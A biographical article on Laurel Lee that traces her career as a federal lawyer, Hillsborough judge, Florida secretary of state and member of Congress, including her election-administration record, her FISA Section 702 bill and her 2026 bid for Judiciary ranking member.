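# Laurel Lee: from judge and Florida secretary of state to Congress

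## Law school, federal practice and the Hillsborough bench, 1996–2019

Laurel Lee is a Republican lawyer who has represented Florida's 15th congressional district in the US House of Representatives since January 2023. From 2007 to 2013 she was an assistant US attorney, a lawyer who prosecutes crimes or handles civil cases for the federal government in one district. Governor Rick Scott then appointed her to the circuit court, Florida's main trial court, in Hillsborough County, which includes Tampa. She sat there until January 2019, when Governor Ron DeSantis made her Florida's secretary of state. She resigned in May 2022 to run for Congress.

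Lee earned a BA in 1996 and a law degree in 1999, both from the University of Florida, according to the American Flood Coalition's profile *Rep. Laurel Lee*. She studied political science as an undergraduate, according to Legisletter's profile *Laurel Lee*.

Accounts differ on what came next. The firmest dates are in the Florida Governor's Press Office's *Governor Scott Appoints Laurel Moore Lee to the Thirteenth Judicial Circuit* (2013), which lists her at the Tampa law firm Carlton Fields from 2003 to 2005, in the federal public defender's office from 2005 to 2007, and in the US attorney's office after that. It omits her clerkship with a federal judge, James S. Moody Jr. Governor DeSantis's staff mentioned the clerkship without a date in an announcement published by Capital Soup as *Governor Ron DeSantis Appoints Judge Laurel M. Lee* (2019). Their wording suggests that she clerked for Moody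 after working at the law firm.

That order is hard to reconcile with the 2013 dates, which show one job following another from 2003 onwards and leave no obvious room for a clerkship after the firm. The clerkship most likely fell between law school and 2003. *Laurel Lee (FL-15)*, a profile from the International Fresh Produce Association, a trade group, lists her work with Moody first and Carlton Fields second. An earlier period at the firm would also explain the difference between the two announcements, though neither mentions one. She was working as a lawyer around Tampa by 2001, since the 2019 announcement lists her as a volunteer for a legal aid project on domestic violence from that year until 2004.

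A judicial law clerk researches the law for a judge and helps draft opinions. Moody sat on the federal trial court for the Middle District of Florida and had earlier been a judge of the Thirteenth Circuit, the state court that Lee later joined, according to an article on his family by the news site Florida Politics. At Carlton Fields she worked on antitrust and complex business litigation, according to *About the Secretary*, her official Florida Department of State biography.

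### Federal practice

In 2005 Lee moved from business disputes to criminal law as an assistant federal public defender in the Middle District, representing people who faced federal charges and could not afford a lawyer. After about two years she became a prosecutor in the same district. Both governors' announcements include the defender's post, but some later profiles, including Legisletter's and Legilist's *Laurel M. Lee*, omit it, so she appears to have gone directly from private practice to prosecution.

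In 2007 Lee joined the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Middle District of Florida, a regional branch of the Justice Department. It covers 35 of the state's 67 counties and has offices in five cities from Jacksonville to Fort Myers, according to its *About the District*. The president appoints the 93 US attorneys with the Senate's consent, and each, as the chief federal law enforcement officer in a district, has wide discretion over how to use the office's resources, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Their assistants work with investigators, present evidence to grand juries, negotiate pleas and try the cases that do not settle.

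Lee prosecuted white-collar crime, violent crime and the sexual exploitation of children. According to her Department of State biography, she also had three special assignments. She was the office's coordinator for the Violence Against Women Act, the 1994 law that, among other things, made it a federal crime to cross a state line to attack a spouse or partner. She also coordinated a multi-agency working group on bankruptcy fraud and was lead prosecutor for what the department called the Child Prostitution Task Force. According to other accounts, she coordinated a federal and state task force on the sexual exploitation of children, which is probably the same body under another name.

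A guilty plea from 2011 gives some idea of that last assignment. *Child sex trafficker pleads guilty in 2 cases* (2011), a news release from US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, names Lee as the prosecutor of a 35-year-old Tampa man. He had used a social networking site to recruit a minor, told her his business was an escort service, and brought her to Tampa to work for him as a prostitute. Officers found her during an undercover operation to recover children from sex trafficking.

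The second case against him came from a separate investigation, in which a detective posed online as a 15-year-old girl and he arranged to meet her for sex. Officers arrested him when he arrived. Because no child was involved, the charge was attempted enticement.

On March 29, 2011, he pleaded guilty to that charge and to sex trafficking of a child. Each carried a maximum sentence of life in prison. The agency issued its press release the same day, before any sentence was imposed.

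The FBI, ICE and the Pinellas County sheriff's office had all investigated the case. A task force usually has its own prosecutor because someone has to combine the work of federal agents and local deputies into one set of charges. The FBI had 39 such task forces and working groups on child prostitution nationwide at the time, and Lee's was presumably among them. She returned to the subject in Congress with the REPORT Act, which, by her account for the Ripon Society, a Republican policy group, strengthens the reporting of child exploitation online.

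### The Thirteenth Circuit

Florida voters elect circuit judges to six-year terms in nonpartisan elections, but when a judge leaves mid-term, the governor fills the seat. Under Article V of the state constitution, the circuit's judicial nominating commission screens applicants and nominates three to six, and the governor must appoint one of them. In a later case from the neighboring Tenth Circuit, Florida Politics reported that DeSantis had chosen his appointee over five other candidates.

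The governor chooses judges from the commission's list and also appoints the commission's members. In September 2012, eight months before choosing Lee, Scott named two people to the Thirteenth Circuit's commission, according to Colodny Fass' *Florida Governor Rick Scott Appoints Two to Thirteenth Circuit Judicial Nominating Commission* (2012). DeSantis has used the same power, most recently in the appointment reported in Tampa Bay Business & Wealth's *Jennie Granahan Tarr appointed to Thirteenth Circuit Judicial Nominating Commission* (2025).

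On May 6, 2013, Scott announced that he was appointing Lee, then 39, to the seat Judge Daniel Sleet had left to join the Second District Court of Appeal.

Florida's constitution requires an appointed judge to stand for election at the first general election at least a year after the appointment, which for Lee was in November 2014. Nobody ran against her. Florida leaves unopposed judicial candidates off the ballot and treats them as elected, so Hillsborough County voters never voted on her as a judge. DeSantis's office and the Department of State both called this a reelection, though it was the first time she had stood for the seat. Her new six-year term would have run until January 2021.

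The circuit sorts its work into divisions, and the 2019 announcement lists four in which Lee presided:

- The Circuit Civil Division heard lawsuits over larger sums, which in those years meant more than $15,000.
- The Civil Appellate Division reviewed civil decisions of the county court, the level below.
- The East County Civil Division was another civil posting.
- The Domestic Relations Division handled divorce, custody and support.

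The list includes no criminal division, which is a little surprising because Lee had spent the previous eight years as a lawyer on criminal cases. The omission may have nothing to do with her preferences, since the chief judge of a Florida circuit assigns judges to divisions.

She also served on two bodies that advise the Florida Supreme Court on how the state's courts should run. One was the Steering Committee on Families and Children in the Courts, which fits her time in domestic relations. The other was the Commission on Trial Court Performance and Accountability, which deals with how to measure and manage the trial courts' work.

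It is much harder to say how she decided her cases. The 2019 announcement and the Department of State biography describe her years on the bench by division and committee, but cite none of her rulings and no higher court decision upholding or reversing one. An assessment of her as a judge would have to start with the Hillsborough court files and the opinions of the Second District Court of Appeal.

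When Lee left the bench, one of her judicial acts made the news: her recusal from a lawsuit over a transportation sales tax that Hillsborough voters had approved in November 2018. One of the parties complained about the position that her husband, the Republican state senator Tom Lee, had taken on the tax, and she recused herself, according to *Florida's New Elections Boss is a Tampa Judge* (2019), a report by the Tampa radio station 970 WFLA. The recusal is not evidence of how she would have ruled.

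Lee's colleagues also praised her for her experience in general. Ashley Moody, the state attorney general and the daughter of the judge for whom Lee had clerked, had served with her as a judge on the Thirteenth Circuit and had known her since university. In *AG Moody Statement on Secretary of State Selection* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2019), Moody said that almost two decades of legal work, including five years as a judge, made Lee "uniquely qualified" to manage Florida's elections, though none of Lee's previous posts had involved running an election.

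## Running Florida's elections as secretary of state, 2019–2022

Lee replaced Mike Ertel, DeSantis's first choice for secretary of state, who served 16 days. Ertel, a former supervisor of elections in Seminole County, resigned in January 2019 after a newspaper obtained photographs of him in blackface at a 2005 party, dressed as a victim of Hurricane Katrina. DeSantis appointed Lee four days later, on January 28, according to WGCU's *DeSantis Names Hillsborough Judge Secretary Of State* (2019).

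Governor DeSantis had considered Lee as a running mate in 2018, according to the Miami Herald's *DeSantis chooses judge as replacement for disgraced secretary of state* (2019). She had no election experience, but the job does not require any. Ken Detzner, who held it from 2012 to 2019, was a beer lobbyist when Governor Jeb Bush first gave him the post on an interim basis. The Miami Herald also reported that, as a judge in 2014, Lee refused to grant a lesbian couple a divorce because Florida then banned same-sex marriage.

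Some accounts call Lee Florida's 30th secretary of state and others the 36th. The Florida Department of State's *Office History* lists every stint in the office separately, which makes her the 36th. Three of the first 36 entries are for acting or interim secretaries, and three more are for people returning to the job. Without those six, Lee is the 30th, which is probably where the lower number comes from.

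Floridians elected their secretary of state until 2003, when the office became appointed, so Lee answered to DeSantis rather than to voters. Besides overseeing elections, her department registered corporations, awarded arts grants and looked after the state's museums and historic sites. During her first year, its archaeologists finished the first phase of research at a 7,000-year-old site under the Gulf off Manasota Key.

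### What the secretary controls

Florida's 67 counties run the voting. Each has a supervisor of elections, who registers voters, prints ballots and runs the polls. The secretary is the state's chief election officer, and the Florida Senate's *Secretary of State as chief election officer* (2015) gives the statutory list of what that involves. Four of its 16 duties matter most for Lee's record:

- She keeps the interpretation of election law uniform, by adopting rules and sending supervisors written directions.
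- She runs the statewide voter registration system.
- She makes preliminary inquiries into suspected election fraud and reports her findings to prosecutors.
- She can sue a supervisor who fails to perform a legal duty.

Before suing, the secretary of state must at least try to confer with the supervisor. If fewer than 60 days remain before an election, the court must hear the case at once.

A commission of the governor and two Cabinet members whom the governor picks certifies the results of state and federal races, under the law reproduced in the Florida House's *Elections Canvassing Commission*. People often wrongly assume that the secretary of state does this.

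A lawsuit that began before Lee took office did the most to define the limits of her authority. Since 1951, Florida law has listed candidates from the party that won the last governor's race first under each office on the ballot. Over nearly 70 years, the rule put Democrats first in 20 general elections and Republicans first in 14, including the ten most recent. In 2018, three voters and six organizations aligned with the Democratic Party sued the secretary of state. They argued that a small number of people vote for whoever is listed first, and that the law gave those votes to Republicans. Jon Krosnick, a Stanford professor who testified for them, estimated the average advantage at about five percentage points. The state's expert disputed the method.

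The trial judge declared the law unconstitutional and ordered Lee and the 67 supervisors to stop following it, although nobody had sued the supervisors.

The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, threw the case out on September 3, 2020. Writing for the majority in *Jacobson v. Florida Secretary of State*, Chief Judge William Pryor (2020) found that the challengers had not proved that the law injured any particular voter, and that fairness in ballot order was a political question that courts had no standard for answering. Most important here, he found that they had sued the wrong official, because the supervisors put the names on the ballot and Lee did not control the supervisors. County voters elect them, county commissions pay them, only the governor can suspend them and only the state senate can remove them. Lee could force them to act only by going to court.

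The dissenting judge thought this understated her power, because she could write rules on ballot layout and send supervisors written directions. Pryor accepted that supervisors "might well be obliged to follow" them, but reasoned that the power to issue rules was not a power to enforce the ballot-order law, and that no rule of hers could override a statute. Under this fine distinction, the secretary has real influence over what 67 counties do, but a voter who objects to the result may have to sue the counties.

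Lee's office had wanted this outcome. Its lawyer told the appeals court that the secretary was not the right defendant, an argument the office had already made and lost in other cases before the same trial judge. The court had issued an earlier version of its opinion that spring, and it helped Lee by August, when a federal trial judge relied on it in a case about Spanish-language ballots. The judge wrote that Lee had no more control over those ballots than over ballot order.

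### Election security after 2016

Limited authority over the counties was also the central difficulty in Lee's first large project. In April 2019 the Justice Department released Special Counsel Robert Mueller's report on Russian interference in the 2016 election. According to the report, the FBI believed Russian military intelligence had entered the network of at least one Florida county government. Lee's department responded on April 18 that it "maintains that the 2016 elections in Florida were not hacked." The department had asked the FBI to name the county, but the FBI had declined.

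Within a month that position was hard to defend. On May 10 the FBI briefed DeSantis, Lee and other officials in Tallahassee, and on May 14 DeSantis announced that Russian hackers had got into two counties' systems, according to WUFT's *DeSantis* (2019). The hackers had used spearphishing, which means sending a targeted email that looks genuine. Brendan Farrington of the Associated Press reported in *Florida governor says Russians accessed 2 voting databases in 2016 election* (2019) that a worker clicked on a link. The hackers reached voter files but not the systems that count votes. Two days later, after the FBI briefed Sen. Rick Scott, who had been governor at the time of the intrusion, his office (2019) gave the same account.

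The department's April statement was right about the vote count and the state's own registration system, but its broader claim that nobody had hacked the election was at best misleading. The department apparently did not know this at the time. DeSantis said that state agents on an FBI task force had access to some of the information, and that he did not know why it had not been shared further.

DeSantis had signed a non-disclosure agreement and would not name the counties, but the press soon identified one as Washington County, in the rural Panhandle. According to WUFT's *DeSantis Orders Elections Security Review* (2019), DeSantis sent Lee a one-page letter on May 22 ordering her to review election security in all 67 counties and make it a top priority, but the letter did not explain how.

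The Florida Governor's Office's *Governor Ron DeSantis Announces Plan to Evaluate Security of Elections Systems*, published on June 17, 2019, described how the review would work. The Department of State and county election supervisors would work together to find weaknesses in the systems and among the people using them, and would fix or reduce those weaknesses before the March 2020 presidential primary. The department would also monitor county networks regularly. Its "cyber navigators," specialists in computer security, would train election staff and help small counties that had little technical support.

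The plan came with $5.1 million, much less than the more than $16 million that counties had received the year before. The legislature provided $2.8 million in new money, and the other $2.3 million was left over from 2018 security grants. Lee's Florida Department of State later approved $2,343,395 of the leftover money for the 55 of Florida's 67 counties that applied, an average of about $42,600 each.

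By January 2020 the department had assessed every county and hired five full-time navigators, according to the Florida Department of State's *Secretary of State Laurel M. Lee Issues Statement*. DeSantis was asking for money to double that number. All 67 supervisors had also signed agreements to share sensitive information with the state, including reports of attempted breaches. These agreements may have been the most useful result, given what had gone wrong in 2016. Lee had no legal power to make counties report to her whenever she liked, but under the agreements they consented to some of that reporting.

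The review is difficult to judge beyond that because Lee would not discuss its findings. At a news conference in Tallahassee before the 2020 elections, she promised as much transparency as possible. She then declined to say which counties the Russians had hacked, what weaknesses her staff had found or whether the state would tell the public about future breaches, according to a press report reposted by the League of Women Voters. The risk of helping hackers is a good reason not to publish a list of weaknesses, but a weaker reason to withhold the names of counties hacked three years earlier. DeSantis had said in May that he thought the names should come out.

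### Joining the voter-data exchange

Lee's department joined the Electronic Registration Information Center, or ERIC, a partnership through which states compare their voter lists. ERIC matches registrations against driver's license records, Social Security data and changes of address to flag people who have moved, died or registered in two states. Members must also write to residents who appear eligible to vote but have not registered.

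County supervisors of both parties had wanted Florida to join a national network for sharing voter registration data for years. The legislature authorized the move in 2018, and Scott signed the bill but never joined, according to Fox 35 Orlando's *Florida to share voter registration data with other states*. DeSantis announced on August 21, 2019, that Florida would join. Fineout (2019) reported for Politico that he overrode resistance inside his own administration, but did not identify who had resisted. Lee publicly supported the move, arguing that accurate lists would reduce the chance of fraud and that letters sent through the program would raise participation. The cost was $1.3 million, which the legislature still had to approve, according to the Miami Herald's *DeSantis commits Florida to participating in national voter registration network*.

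ERIC accepted Florida that December, according to the Florida Governor's Office's *Governor Ron DeSantis Announces Florida's Membership in the Electronic Registration Information Center* (2019). In 2020 the Florida Department of State used ERIC's data for its first statewide registration campaign, aimed at more than two million people who seemed eligible but had not registered. Florida withdrew in March 2023, under Lee's successor, as several Republican-led states turned against the organization.

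### The 2020 election

The registration campaign urged people to sign up by October 5, 2020, the deadline for the presidential election. That evening the state's online registration site failed. Lee said it had been receiving 1.1 million requests an hour. The next day she reopened registration until 7 p.m.

Voting-rights groups sued for more time to register voters. On October 9 Mark Walker, the chief federal trial judge in Tallahassee, rejected their request. He sharply criticized the state's failure to keep the site working, but concluded that reopening registration so close to the election risked too much disruption. Responsibility for this episode is clearer than for most disputes of Lee's tenure, because the statute puts the secretary in charge of the registration system and the county supervisors had no part in the crash.

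The 2020 election went smoothly. More than 11.14 million Floridians voted, a record, according to CBS Miami (2020). The Florida Conference of Catholic Bishops' *Florida's election results certified, legislature holds organization session* puts turnout at 77%. Donald Trump carried the state by 371,686 votes, and only one legislative race, for a state senate seat in Miami-Dade County, went to a recount.

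On November 17, Lee led the meeting at which the canvassing commission certified the results. DeSantis, Attorney General Ashley Moody and Chief Financial Officer Jimmy Patronis joined by phone. The meeting lasted two minutes and the certification about 30 seconds, according to WTSP.

Lee's office deserves some credit for Florida's smooth 2020 election, especially for the preparation, but the 67 county election supervisors and their staff did most of the work. The wide margin also helped, because it gave people less reason to look for problems. Florida's recounts in 2000 and 2018 had exposed problems that a lopsided result would have hidden.

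In 2021, as Trump continued to dispute his national defeat, Republican activists and a few Republican legislators called for an audit of Florida's vote, although he had won the state. Lee did not order one. Florida law already required every county to audit a sample of its results after each election, and her department had treated the 2020 election as a success from the start. On December 23, 2020, it issued a release in which she credited DeSantis for a "Successful Election Year," according to the Florida Department of State's list of releases (2020).

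### Two laws she defended

Lee was a defendant in several voting-rights cases because plaintiffs who challenge a state election law usually sue the official in charge of elections. The two largest cases concerned laws that the legislature had written and DeSantis had signed, and Lee's role was to carry them out and defend them.

In November 2018 Florida voters approved Amendment 4, which restored the vote to most people with felony convictions once they had completed "all terms of sentence." The following year the legislature defined those terms to include fines, fees, court costs and restitution. People who could not afford to pay sued DeSantis, Lee and other officials, arguing that the state was making the right to vote depend on wealth. The state answered that financial penalties are part of a sentence, just as prison time is. The Florida Supreme Court read the amendment the same way in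 an advisory opinion in January 2020.

In May 2020, Robert Hinkle, a federal trial judge, ruled that Florida could not bar people from voting over debts they were unable to pay. The state appealed, and on September 11, 2020, the full Eleventh Circuit reversed the decision 6–4 in *Jones v. Governor of Florida*. The majority held that states may require people to complete their whole sentence, including the financial part, before they vote again. The payment rule therefore remained in effect for the presidential election.

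Lee's department had to apply that rule, though she did not write it. The Division of Elections, which reported to her, had to check whether newly registered people with convictions were eligible. At the time of the trial, it had 85,000 of these registrations waiting and had not finished checking any of them. The state argued that these people could stay on the rolls until it had credible information that they were ineligible, and the majority accepted this as fair treatment. But voters unsure about an old debt might wait years for an answer from the state, and voting while ineligible can be a crime.

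The second case was about Senate Bill 90, which DeSantis signed in May 2021, months after the state had celebrated its 2020 election. The law limited when and how counties could use drop boxes for mail ballots, put new duties on groups that register voters, and widened the ban on soliciting voters near polling places. The League of Women Voters of Florida and other groups sued Lee and the county supervisors, whom plaintiffs had good reason to include after *Jacobson*. The groups argued that the law deliberately made voting harder for Black Floridians. The state denied any racial purpose and defended the measures as protection against fraud and disorder.

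Walker also heard this case, *League of Women Voters of Florida v. Lee*, and found on March 31, 2022, that the legislature had intentionally discriminated against Black voters. He blocked the main provisions and ordered Florida, for ten years, to get court approval for certain new election rules. The Eleventh Circuit suspended his order on May 6, ten days before Lee left office.

In April 2023 the appeals court reversed most of the decision. It held that the evidence did not support a finding of intentional discrimination and ended the requirement for advance approval. The challengers kept only a ruling that part of the solicitation ban was too vague to enforce. By then Cord Byrd had replaced Lee as the defendant.

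### The casino petitions and her resignation

In 2021 Lee's fellow secretaries of state elected her secretary of their national association's executive board, according to the Florida Department of State's *Florida Secretary of State Laurel M. Lee Elected to Serve*. In January 2022 her department asked Attorney General Moody to investigate petition forms for a state constitutional amendment to allow more casinos, because election officials suspected that some of the forms were fraudulent.

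Unlike the court cases, the referral was Lee's own decision. She could go no further, because only a prosecutor could bring charges. She found the forms suspicious enough to pass on, but the referral did not establish who had falsified them or whether the campaign's organizers knew.

Later that year the department gained an Office of Election Crimes and Security, but Lee left soon afterward. On May 12, 2022, DeSantis's staff announced that she would resign effective May 16, three months before the state's primary. Her letter gave no reason, though news outlets were already reporting that she was considering a run for Congress, according to WGCU's *Florida Secretary of State Laurel Lee steps down* (2022). On May 13, DeSantis chose Byrd, a Republican state representative from Neptune Beach, to replace her, as Fox 4's *Gov. Ron DeSantis taps State Rep. Cord Byrd* reported.

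## Winning a seat in Congress and working through its committees

Florida gained a 28th House seat after the 2020 census and had to redraw its districts. DeSantis vetoed the legislature's map, his staff drew another, and he signed it on April 22, 2022. The new map put the 15th district in the suburbs north and east of Tampa, covering parts of Hillsborough, Pasco and Polk counties. Scott Franklin, the Republican who had represented the old 15th, ran in the 18th instead, so the seat had no incumbent. About three weeks after the signing, Lee announced her resignation as secretary of state.

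Groups that sued over the map had named Lee as a defendant, although the secretary of state does not draw districts.

### Three elections

Five Republicans ran in the August 2022 primary. Lee won with a little over 41%, ahead of Kelli Stargel, a state senator from Lakeland, who took about 28%. In November she beat the Democrat Alan Cohn, a former television journalist, by 58.5% to 41.5%. Trump had carried the same area by only about three points in 2020, but 2022 was an exceptionally good year for Florida Republicans. DeSantis won 59% of the district's vote on the same ballot, so Lee's margin was probably due more to the strong Republican year than to her own appeal.

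In April 2023, Lee endorsed DeSantis for president before he had formally entered the race. She was the only member of Florida's congressional delegation to back him. Trump held this against her. In late March 2024, two months after DeSantis had dropped out, Trump posted a call for a "MAGA" Republican to run against her. Candidates had about a month left to file, but no officeholder challenged her, and she won the nomination that August.

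In November 2024 Lee defeated Pat Kemp, a Hillsborough County commissioner, by 56.2% to 43.8%. Trump carried the district by a similar margin, 55% to 44%, so few Republican voters there seem to have held the quarrel against her.

Her third race was in a very different district. DeSantis signed another congressional map on May 4, 2026, after the state House passed it 83–28 and the Senate 21–17, according to The Capitolist's *DeSantis finalizes Florida congressional redistricting map* (2026). He and his aides argued that Florida needed it because of population growth since the census and to make the districts "race-neutral," according to PBS's *Florida legislature approves new congressional map intended to boost Republicans in midterms*. Axios' *How Florida's new congressional districts sliced up Tampa Bay* (2026) reports that Matt Isbell, a Democratic elections analyst, said the map divided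 downtown Tampa's Democratic voters to make a seat there easier for Republicans to win.

Lee's district took in some of those voters, including those in East Tampa. It gained about 3,000 Black residents from Kathy Castor's heavily Democratic district, the Miami Herald reported. The 15th lost its part of Polk County and stretched north through Hernando County into Citrus County. Both counties are strongly Republican and more than offset the Tampa voters. The new district had voted 59–39 for Trump in 2024, according to Jax Today.

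The danger to Lee was therefore in the primary. Only 36% of the new district's population came from her old one, and half came from the old 12th, according to Inside Elections' *Florida House*. Most of the new district's Republicans had never seen her name on a congressional ballot. Lee's home was just outside the district, in the new 14th, but she could still run because the US Constitution requires House members to live in their state, not their district. Steve Champion, a Hernando County commissioner, had announced a challenge by May 5, and the northern territory could leave her vulnerable, according to Ellis Insight (2026).

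Lee became the nominee in the August 18 primary and won again on November 3, according to *Hernando County election results* (Meszaros, 2026), a report for the public radio station WUSF. The report appeared less than an hour after Florida's last polls closed, which suggests that the race was not close.

### Committees and election bills

Lee has sat on four committees. Two of the assignments have run through both the 118th Congress (2023–2025) and the 119th (2025–2027):

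- **Judiciary** (both Congresses) handles federal courts, criminal law, immigration and surveillance, and oversees the Justice Department. It also usually considers articles of impeachment before the full House votes on them.
- **House Administration** (both Congresses) runs the House's internal operations and writes federal election and campaign finance law.
- **Homeland Security** (118th only) oversees the Department of Homeland Security, including its work on borders and cybersecurity.
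- **Energy and Commerce** (119th only) covers energy, health care, telecommunications and consumer protection.

Lee is vice chair of the House Administration Committee in the 119th Congress and chairs its Subcommittee on Elections, according to Legisletter's *Representative Laurel Lee, Republican from Florida*. She also chaired the subcommittee in the 118th Congress. It is unusual for a first-term member to hold that post, but few of her colleagues had run a state's elections department.

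Moving to Congress changed what Lee could do about elections. As Florida's secretary of state, she had carried out laws that other people wrote and had little direct control over the counties. Under Article I of the US Constitution, Congress can override state rules on the times, places and manner of electing its own members. A subcommittee chair can hold hearings and promote bills that use this power, but cannot give orders to state or county officials.

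Her first large project there was the American Confidence in Elections Act, a Republican bill sponsored by Bryan Steil of Wisconsin, the chairman of House Administration. It would have given states more federal data for checking whether registered voters were citizens and required photo identification to vote in Washington, DC, where Congress has direct authority. Republicans said it would raise public confidence without a federal takeover of state elections. Democrats objected that it would make voting harder and impose rules on a city whose residents have no voting member of Congress. The committee approved the bill in July 2023. Steil was still promoting it at a press conference the following January, according to Lee's office, but the full House never voted on it.

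The Ballots by Election Day Act, from September 2026, is narrower. As its title indicates, it would make Election Day the deadline for ballots to arrive. In 2024, more than a dozen states still counted mail ballots that voters had sent on time but election offices received days later.

Supporters of an Election Day deadline argue that it gives every voter the same cutoff and produces results sooner. They also argue that people are less likely to suspect fraud if late-arriving ballots cannot change who is ahead. Opponents mainly object that some people would lose their votes because of slow mail, which they cannot control. They also point out that a state can already choose this deadline.

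Florida's experience partly supports both sides. The state requires domestic mail ballots to arrive by 7 p.m. on Election Day, and it ran a large mail election under that rule in 2020 while Lee was secretary of state, so the deadline is workable. But Florida gives overseas voters ten extra days in presidential primaries and general elections, and much of its speed comes from letting counties start processing mail ballots weeks in advance. A national deadline alone would not make slower states count as quickly as Florida.

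Lee's background as a prosecutor shows more clearly in a smaller bill. In January 2024 she and Joe Neguse, a Colorado Democrat, introduced the Combating Online Fentanyl Trafficking Act to strengthen the workforce that detects and prosecutes online sales of the drug.

### The surveillance law

Her most consequential bill was the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act of 2024. It renewed and amended Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the government compel American communications companies to help it collect the emails, calls and messages of foreigners outside the United States. A special court approves the program's general rules, usually once a year, but does not issue a warrant for each target.

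Agencies may not use Section 702 to target Americans or anyone inside the country. But when a foreign target writes to an American, the government gets that conversation too. The FBI receives part of the collected material and can search it for an American's name, phone number or email address, also without a warrant.

Those searches were at the center of the dispute. In May 2023 the government released a surveillance court opinion describing improper FBI searches for information on people arrested during the 2020 racial justice protests and on 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The FBI responded that it had since tightened its rules.

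House Republicans disagreed over whether the FBI should need a warrant to search for an American's communications. The Judiciary Committee, chaired by Jim Jordan, approved a bill that would have required one. The Intelligence Committee preferred stricter internal controls and no general warrant requirement. Speaker Mike Johnson needed a compromise, and Lee became its lead sponsor. Although she sat on the Judiciary Committee, her bill was closer to the Intelligence Committee's position.

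Supporters of a warrant requirement argued that the Fourth Amendment protects Americans' private messages no matter how the government obtained them, and that looking up a particular American in those messages is a new search that needs a judge's approval. Opponents replied that the government had already collected the messages lawfully. They added that agents often run these searches at the start of an inquiry, before they could show a judge probable cause, and sometimes to warn an American targeted by a foreign hacker or spy. The warrant proposal included exceptions for emergencies and some cybersecurity searches, which met part of this objection but would not have covered every early lead.

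On April 10, 2024, Trump urged Republicans to "KILL FISA," complaining that the FBI had used the law to spy on his 2016 campaign. He was referring to surveillance of a former campaign adviser, which took place under a different part of the act from the one Lee's bill would renew. That afternoon 19 Republicans joined the Democrats to stop the bill from reaching the floor, by 228 votes to 193. Johnson then shortened the renewal from five years to two, which won over enough of the 19 to bring the bill back.

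Two days later, an amendment to add the warrant requirement failed in the House on a 212–212 tie. Both parties were divided, with 128 Republicans and 84 Democrats voting for it. The House then passed the bill 273–147, with more Democrats than Republicans in favor. The Senate passed it 60–34, and President Joe Biden signed it on April 20.

The law left warrantless searches in place but restricted them:

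- The FBI may no longer search the material solely to find evidence of a crime, with limited exceptions.
- An FBI supervisor or attorney must approve a search for an American's information in advance, except in an emergency. Searches aimed at elected officials, political organizations or the media need approval from higher up.
- The Justice Department must audit the FBI's searches for information on Americans.

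Other provisions expanded the program. The House added an amendment that lets the government compel help from many businesses beyond communications companies if they have access to equipment that carries messages. Supporters said it closed a narrow gap that a court had found. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, warned that the wording could cover ordinary businesses that had never handled surveillance orders. The text exempts homes, hotels and restaurants, among other places, but is much broader than the gap its supporters described.

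How much the law protects Americans depends on whether the FBI follows rules that it had broken before. Those rules are now in statute and come with audits, a real change from internal policy that a director could alter. But no judge reviews an ordinary search beforehand.

A federal trial judge in Brooklyn soon gave supporters of a warrant requirement some backing. In a ruling in *United States v. Hasbajrami* made public in January 2025, Judge LaShann DeArcy Hall found that the FBI had needed a warrant to search Section 702 material for a US resident's communications. She still let prosecutors use the evidence, because agents had relied in good faith on the rules at the time. The ruling concerned searches from more than a decade earlier and does not bind other courts. The two-year renewal set Section 702 to expire in April 2026 unless Congress acted again.

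### The Mayorkas impeachment and the Trump shooting

The same week Biden signed her bill, the Senate ended the impeachment of Alejandro Mayorkas, the secretary of homeland security. Lee was one of 11 Republican managers, the House members who act as prosecutors in a Senate trial. The House had voted 214–213 to impeach Mayorkas in February 2024, after a first attempt failed a week earlier. It charged him in two articles with refusing to enforce immigration law and breaching the public's trust.

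Lee had argued that the administration "deliberately defied the orders of courts," according to her office. Democrats replied that this was a policy dispute, which the Constitution does not treat as grounds for removal. On April 17 the Senate's Democratic majority dismissed both articles without a trial, so Lee and the other managers never presented their case.

After a gunman wounded Trump at a rally in Butler, Pennsylvania, on July 13, 2024, the House voted 416–0 to set up a task force to investigate. It became Lee's next special assignment when leaders named her and six other Republicans to it, along with six Democrats. The task force later also investigated the second attempt, at Trump's golf course in West Palm Beach that September. In its final report, in December 2024, the task force found that the Butler shooting was preventable and faulted the Secret Service for poor planning, unclear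 responsibilities and weak communication with local police.

### The contest to succeed Jordan

Republicans lost the House in the November 2026 elections, and with it every committee chair they held, including Lee's. An unofficial and still incomplete count by the elections website The Green Papers (2026) gave Democrats 255 seats and Republicans 169. When the 120th Congress opens in January 2027, the highest position a Republican can hold on any House committee is ranking member, the minority party's senior member.

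That post is about to open on Judiciary. Jim Jordan said in September that he would not seek to keep the top Republican position there, according to the Washington Examiner's *Jim Jordan to relinquish House Oversight and Judiciary gavels, stirring leadership speculation* (2026). After the election, House Republicans chose him as their leader for the new Congress, according to Richardson's *What to know about Jim Jordan, the House Republicans' next leader* (2026). On November 18, Lee announced that she would run to succeed him on the committee. She is running against Lance Gooden of Texas and Scott Fitzgerald of Wisconsin.

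A ranking member directs the minority's staff and leads its questioning of witnesses, but the chair sets the agenda and controls subpoenas. The ranking member's job matters more than usual because Democrats have not ruled out impeaching Trump. The incoming chair, Jamie Raskin of Maryland, led the prosecution in Trump's second impeachment. Lee told Politico she expects Democrats to pursue Trump or members of his Cabinet, according to Raw Story's *Jim Jordan's promotion sets off GOP war as Trump troubles loom* (2026).

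Lee is the only one of the three who has been a judge, and she has been both a federal prosecutor and a federal public defender. She has also served as an impeachment manager, though for the prosecution. But she has the least seniority, since Gooden entered the House in 2019 and Fitzgerald in 2021. A former House aide told Politico that Gooden had the advantage because of his seniority and his close relationship with the White House. Fitzgerald has circulated a plan that includes forcing Democrats to vote on subpoenas.

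Seniority may count for less than it once did. *Next GOP battle* (Santaliz, 2026) reported that many Republicans favor Brandon Gill, a first-term Texan, over a three-term colleague in the parallel contest for the Oversight Committee. But Gill appeals to them as a combative defender of Trump, and by that standard Lee's support for DeSantis is a disadvantage. It hurts her with colleagues who want someone the White House trusts. Raw Story suggested that it could also hurt her with Trump's voters, but they have no vote in this contest.

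The Steering Committee, which recommends Republican committee leaders, is due to choose in the second week of December 2026. The full House Republican conference then votes on its recommendation.

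## The House AI Task Force and her technology bills

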